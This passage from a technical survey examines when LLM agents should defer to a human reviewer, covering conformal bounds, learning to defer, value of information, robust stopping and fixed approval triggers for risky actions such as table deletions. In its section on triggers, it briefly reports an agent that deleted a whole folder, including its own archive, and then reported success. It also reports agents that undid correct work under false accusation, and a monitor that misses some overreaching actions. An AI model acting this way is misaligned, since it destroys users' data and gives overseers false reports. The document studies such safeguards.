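*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares a guarantee of this general kind with ordinary thresholds. Three language models debated multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. The system answered once similar past debates showed that the answer was reliable enough, and otherwise deferred to a human. Across four sets of questions, it answered 28 to 84% of the questions, and 89 to 97% of its answers were right. When the researchers tuned simpler thresholds to answer the same share of questions, accuracy differed by at most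 1.6 percentage points. Their method has the advantage of turning a stated limit on wrong answers into a threshold before deployment. However, the limits in these tests were 22 to 38% of all questions, which is so loose that answering every question would also have met them.

### Long tasks and changing cases

The conformal guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Steps within a task are not exchangeable, because each depends on what the agent did before. Deployers could give each step its own limit, but Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that without a model of how the steps depend on one another, the limits add up. In a task with 200 steps, a 1% limit per step adds up to 200%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.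 To keep the total within 10%, each step would need a limit of 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 past cases.

Ren and colleagues avoid this by treating a whole task as one case. They score each past task by the lowest score the model gave to any of its correct steps. Longer tasks tend to have lower minimum scores, so the cutoff falls, more options exceed it, and the robot asks for help more often. In a test with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorted food items over several steps. It completed 74% of its trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of its trials.

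*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) also calibrates on complete runs, combining the risk scores of an agent's searches, tool calls and final answer. In one test, the agent answered questions using retrieved documents, and the limit on accepted failures was 8%. After the researchers made retrieval harder, a threshold based only on the final answer let failures through in 32% of runs. A threshold based on the whole run let through almost none, but it intervened in 69% of runs instead of 45%.

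Such a change breaks exchangeability, so Opoku and Banahene add a margin that grows as new runs look less like the old ones. In their audit, the median margin after the change was 67.5 percentage points, while the actual failure rate was 0.3%. A margin that large leaves no useful guarantee, and they recommend treating it as a warning that the calibration data no longer fit.

The agent's own decisions can also change the cases it faces. If it deletes the obviously unused tables first, the remaining ones are harder than those in the company's records. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls this problem feedback covariate shift, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) corrects for it by reweighting the past cases. The agent also loses a guarantee that assumed a single check if it reads the access logs every day until its score passes the threshold. Similarly, *From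 Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that its guarantee holds at a fixed round of debate but not when the system stops as soon as one answer remains.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains the handover decision on records of how the agent and the engineer each did. As Lin and colleagues state the objective, training minimizes the average of

(1 − r) × agent's loss + r × (engineer's loss + c_l),

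where r is 1 if the agent hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the joint training of a predictor and a deferral rule to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016, and credits Madras and colleagues with including a human expert's decisions in the cost.

Because r jumps from 0 to 1, training has to use a smoother substitute for this objective. Mozannar and Sontag showed that common confidence-based substitutes can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Their own substitute does not have this flaw, and it treats "defer" as one more label the classifier can choose.

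To train such a rule for deletions, the company needs tables that the agent and the engineer have judged independently, and a record of whether each table was needed. Since a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, the agent should ask whenever the engineer's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than one percentage point. If the two disagree on 5% of tables, measuring the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 2,000 tables.

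Censoring is less of a problem here than in most deferral decisions. If the engineer keeps a table, the company can eventually tell from its access log whether anything reads it, so it learns whether the agent was right either way. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) covers this kind of setting, where outcomes always arrive but the expert's answers arrive only when the system asks for them. The company would still have to ask the engineer about some tables the agent is sure of, and a table used only for annual reports could take a year to label.

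Lin and colleagues add that the benefit of a review can disappear while the risk of failure stays the same. Before the agent deletes the table, a 3% chance that it is in use may justify a review. Once the table and its backups are gone, a review can't bring back the data. A rule trained on the benefit of reviews can learn this difference. But that benefit depends on the particular agent and engineer, so the rule needs new data if either is replaced.

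### The value of an answer

Value of information, a concept from 1960s decision theory, is how much an answer would improve the next decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an agent should ask its user a question:

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The agent asks the question with the largest value after subtracting its cost, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

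Suppose deleting an unused table saves $40 in storage and maintenance. Deleting the table now is worth 0.97 × $40 − 0.03 × $5,000, or about −$111, while leaving it alone is worth $0. If an engineer could say for certain whether the table is in use, the agent would delete it 97% of the time, for an average gain of $38.80. This is less than the $50 cost of a review, so the agent should leave the table alone without asking. Under the one-shot rule, the agent would ask for a review, because that rule compares only acting and asking.

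If the migration can't finish until the table is gone, deleting an unused table might be worth $500. Deleting the table now is then worth $335 on average, and deleting it only after a reliable answer is worth $485. The answer adds $150, so the agent should ask.

Questions are harder to value when each answers only part of the problem. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an annual audit uses the table and a 1% chance that an old script does. The finance team knows about the audit, the operations team knows about the script, and a message to either costs $5. If deletion saves $40, the risk must fall below 0.8% before the agent should delete the table. One team's answer cannot bring it that low, so either question alone has zero value. Asking both teams would gain about $29 on average after paying for the messages. Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, so it would ask neither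 team and keep the table.

Lin and colleagues also describe a rule that picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. Applied to the table, this rule could lead the agent to ask the finance team even if it could not ask the operations team and the finance team's answer would make no difference to the decision.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed low-stakes and high-stakes guesses, with a small penalty for each question, it scored 14.14, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. The method has no threshold to tune, but the researchers supplied the payoffs and the penalty for each question. The models supplied the probabilities, so the method's performance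 depends on how accurate those estimates are.

In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) calculate the value of information for each parameter of a tool. For a deletion, the parameters might be the table's name and whether it is in the live or the test database. An agent may be sure that it should delete a table but unsure which database the user meant. Their agent covered 7 to 39% more on ambiguous tasks than strong alternatives, while asking 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

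A simpler method needs no payoffs or probabilities. In the essay *Knowing When to Ask*, an agent rates asking a question on the same scale as its other actions and takes the action with the highest rating. In tests on classifying goods for customs, the share of questions followed by a correct next step ranged from 50% to 74%. But nothing ensures that the agent's ratings would reflect the $5,000 cost of a mistaken deletion.

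### Preparing for the worst of several models

Robust stopping uses a set of plausible models and chooses the action with the best worst-case result across them. Suppose that before checking the logs, the agent thought there was a 20% chance that the table was in use. If a table in use has a 95% chance of being read in any month, 30 days without a read lowers the agent's estimate to about 1%. If many tables serve only annual reports, so that the chance of a read is 30%, the estimate falls only to 15%. The agent's actual estimate of 3% is between the two.

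The threshold rule still works for a single decision. The agent applies the usual threshold to the lowest plausible probability that the table is unused, 85%, and asks. If the engineer is always right, this caution can only lead to more deferral. But if the engineer's accuracy might be as low as 80%, asking could cost $1,050 on average, compared with $750 for deleting, so an agent guarding against the worst case would delete the table without asking.

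When the agent can also wait, the calculation works backward from the last date:

value now = the larger of (value of stopping now) and (lowest expected value of waiting across the models)

*Reflected Backward Stochastic Difference Equations and Optimal Stopping Problems under g-expectation* (2013) attributes this recursion to Riedel. If stopping has a known value, uncertainty about the models reduces only the value of waiting, so the decision maker stops sooner. *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2019) finds this effect for investment decisions. *Optimal decision under ambiguity for diffusion processes* (Christensen, 2011) considers a process that might suddenly crash, and finds that the best strategy before the crash has the same form as usual but a lower threshold. The agent faces a similar choice between asking today and waiting for another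 month of logs. Asking has a known value, but the agent may learn little from the logs, so a cautious agent asks earlier.

With a limited review budget, caution can have either effect. In the original two-date example, the agent had a 10% chance of going off track between the dates, and the threshold with one review left was 0.436. Suppose this chance could be anything from 0 to 20%:

- If the model rewards each error that a review finds, the worst case is that no new errors appear. Keeping the review is then less valuable, and the threshold falls to 0.368.
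- If the model counts damage, the worst case is a 20% chance of going off track. The review is then more useful later, and the threshold rises to 0.556.

The two ways of counting gave the same threshold when there was one known model and no repair. With several models they give different thresholds, because the total damage without any reviews depends on the model. An employer would probably count damage, and in that case the cautious choice is to save the review.

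The recursion also requires a time-consistent set of models. *Reflected Backward Stochastic Difference Equations with Finite State and their applications* (2010) explains that the set must already contain any model made by combining its members in a certain way. For example, if the set allows the logs to be reliable in both months or unreliable in both, it must also allow them to be reliable in one month and unreliable in the next. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) shows that even with such a set, if a decision maker weighs the best case as well as the worst, the plan that is best today may no longer be best tomorrow.

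A belief threshold is also harder to use when a POMDP's transition or signal probabilities are uncertain, because each possible model gives a different belief for the same evidence, as the logs did, and the agent has no single number to compare with a boundary. The threshold is easier to keep when the models give the same belief for the evidence so far and differ only in their predictions about the future.

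Robust rules can also allow for errors in a score. Suppose the agent's score may be up to 10 points too high or too low. For an ordinary billing change, preparing for the worst case raises the threshold from 75% to 85%. Rothblum and Yona instead minimize the largest possible regret, which is the loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight. For one decision with equal possible errors in both directions, this leaves the threshold at 75%. For the table, the agent should always ask under both approaches, because even a score of 100% could mean a true probability of 90%.

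### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger requires review before certain types of actions, whatever the agent believes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one list names forbidden actions, another names permitted ones, and everything else goes to a human. Designers sort the actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do.

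Triggers can catch mistakes that an agent doesn't recognize as risky. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the instructions began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the same folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. A trigger for mass deletions would have stopped it without any estimate of risk.

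The evidence on how well triggers work is mixed. *POLAR* (2026) blocks tool calls that have no acceptable way to undo them, and average reward rose for four of the six airline agents in the test. Feng and colleagues compared handwritten rules with their calibrated threshold on 150 phone tasks designed to involve harmful actions:

| Safeguard | Harm rate | Tasks handled correctly | Unnecessary interventions |
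|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 44% | 1.6% |
| Handwritten rules | 24.4% | 47% | 46.2% |
| Calibrated threshold | 4.4% | 80% | 19.2% |

The calibrated threshold handled far more tasks correctly than the rules did, but it did not reduce the harm rate below that of the agent without safeguards. The harm rate for the rules is hard to interpret, because a filter that only blocks actions should not make harm seven times as common. Feng and colleagues attribute the increase to rules that do not fit changing screens, which would explain why the rules missed some harm but not why harm rose so much.

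Rules that match the text of a command can also miss the same action in another form. A trigger for the command that deletes a table may miss a script that contains it, or a different command that empties the table. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes first running each shell command in a temporary copy of the system and judging it by its effects. This would reveal that a script deletes a table, but not that an audit will need the table in ten months. Using a model to judge commands brings back the problem of model errors. According to the same paper, Anthropic reports that Claude Code's automatic check misses 17% of real actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

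A trigger also can't adjust to the case. If the agent creates and deletes 50 temporary tables during the migration, a trigger for every deletion sends all 50 to the engineer along with the one that matters. After approving so many, the engineer may approve that one without looking. Adding temporary tables to the permitted list fixes this, but someone has to think of each exception in advance.

### Combining triggers with a tuned score

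Triggers and scores have different weaknesses, so a system can use both. Lin and colleagues suggest limiting the worst damage with fixed restrictions and using uncertainty estimates for less drastic interventions, though they found little research on combining the two. The billing agent could use a trigger for every irreversible deletion and a tuned threshold for everything else.

Whether someone can undo an action depends partly on the system around the agent. *Parallax* (2026) saves a snapshot before any destructive action, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems, such as sending an email. Suppose restoring the table from a backup costs $200. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, the old script would probably fail while someone could still restore the table, but the audit would come too late. The expected cost of deleting the table is then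 1% × $200 + 2% × $5,000, or $102, so the agent should still ask. If the company keeps backups for 13 months, the expected cost is 3% × $200, or $6, and the agent can delete the table without a review.

The trigger and the score can also apply to the same action. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 agents, which undid correct work when falsely accused of mistakes. One gate required evidence from the agent or a second confirmation from the user before every irreversible action, and it reduced this overcorrection by about 72%. Another gate applied only when the recent conversation showed warning signs, and it reduced overcorrection by about 74%. The second gate should interrupt people less often, but it gives no protection when the warning signs are missing. Because many agents' signals are poor at separating failures from successes, an always-on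 gate is safer for a table with no backup.

Reviews that a trigger requires also take up the engineer's time. If they come out of the same budget as the others, the agent may have no reviews left when it reaches the deletion, so deployers can set some aside. With five reviews left and two irreversible deletions ahead, for example, the agent should use the threshold for three reviews. The required reviews also provide some of the outcomes that a threshold rule censors, because they include actions that the agent was confident about. They do this only for the types of action on the list.
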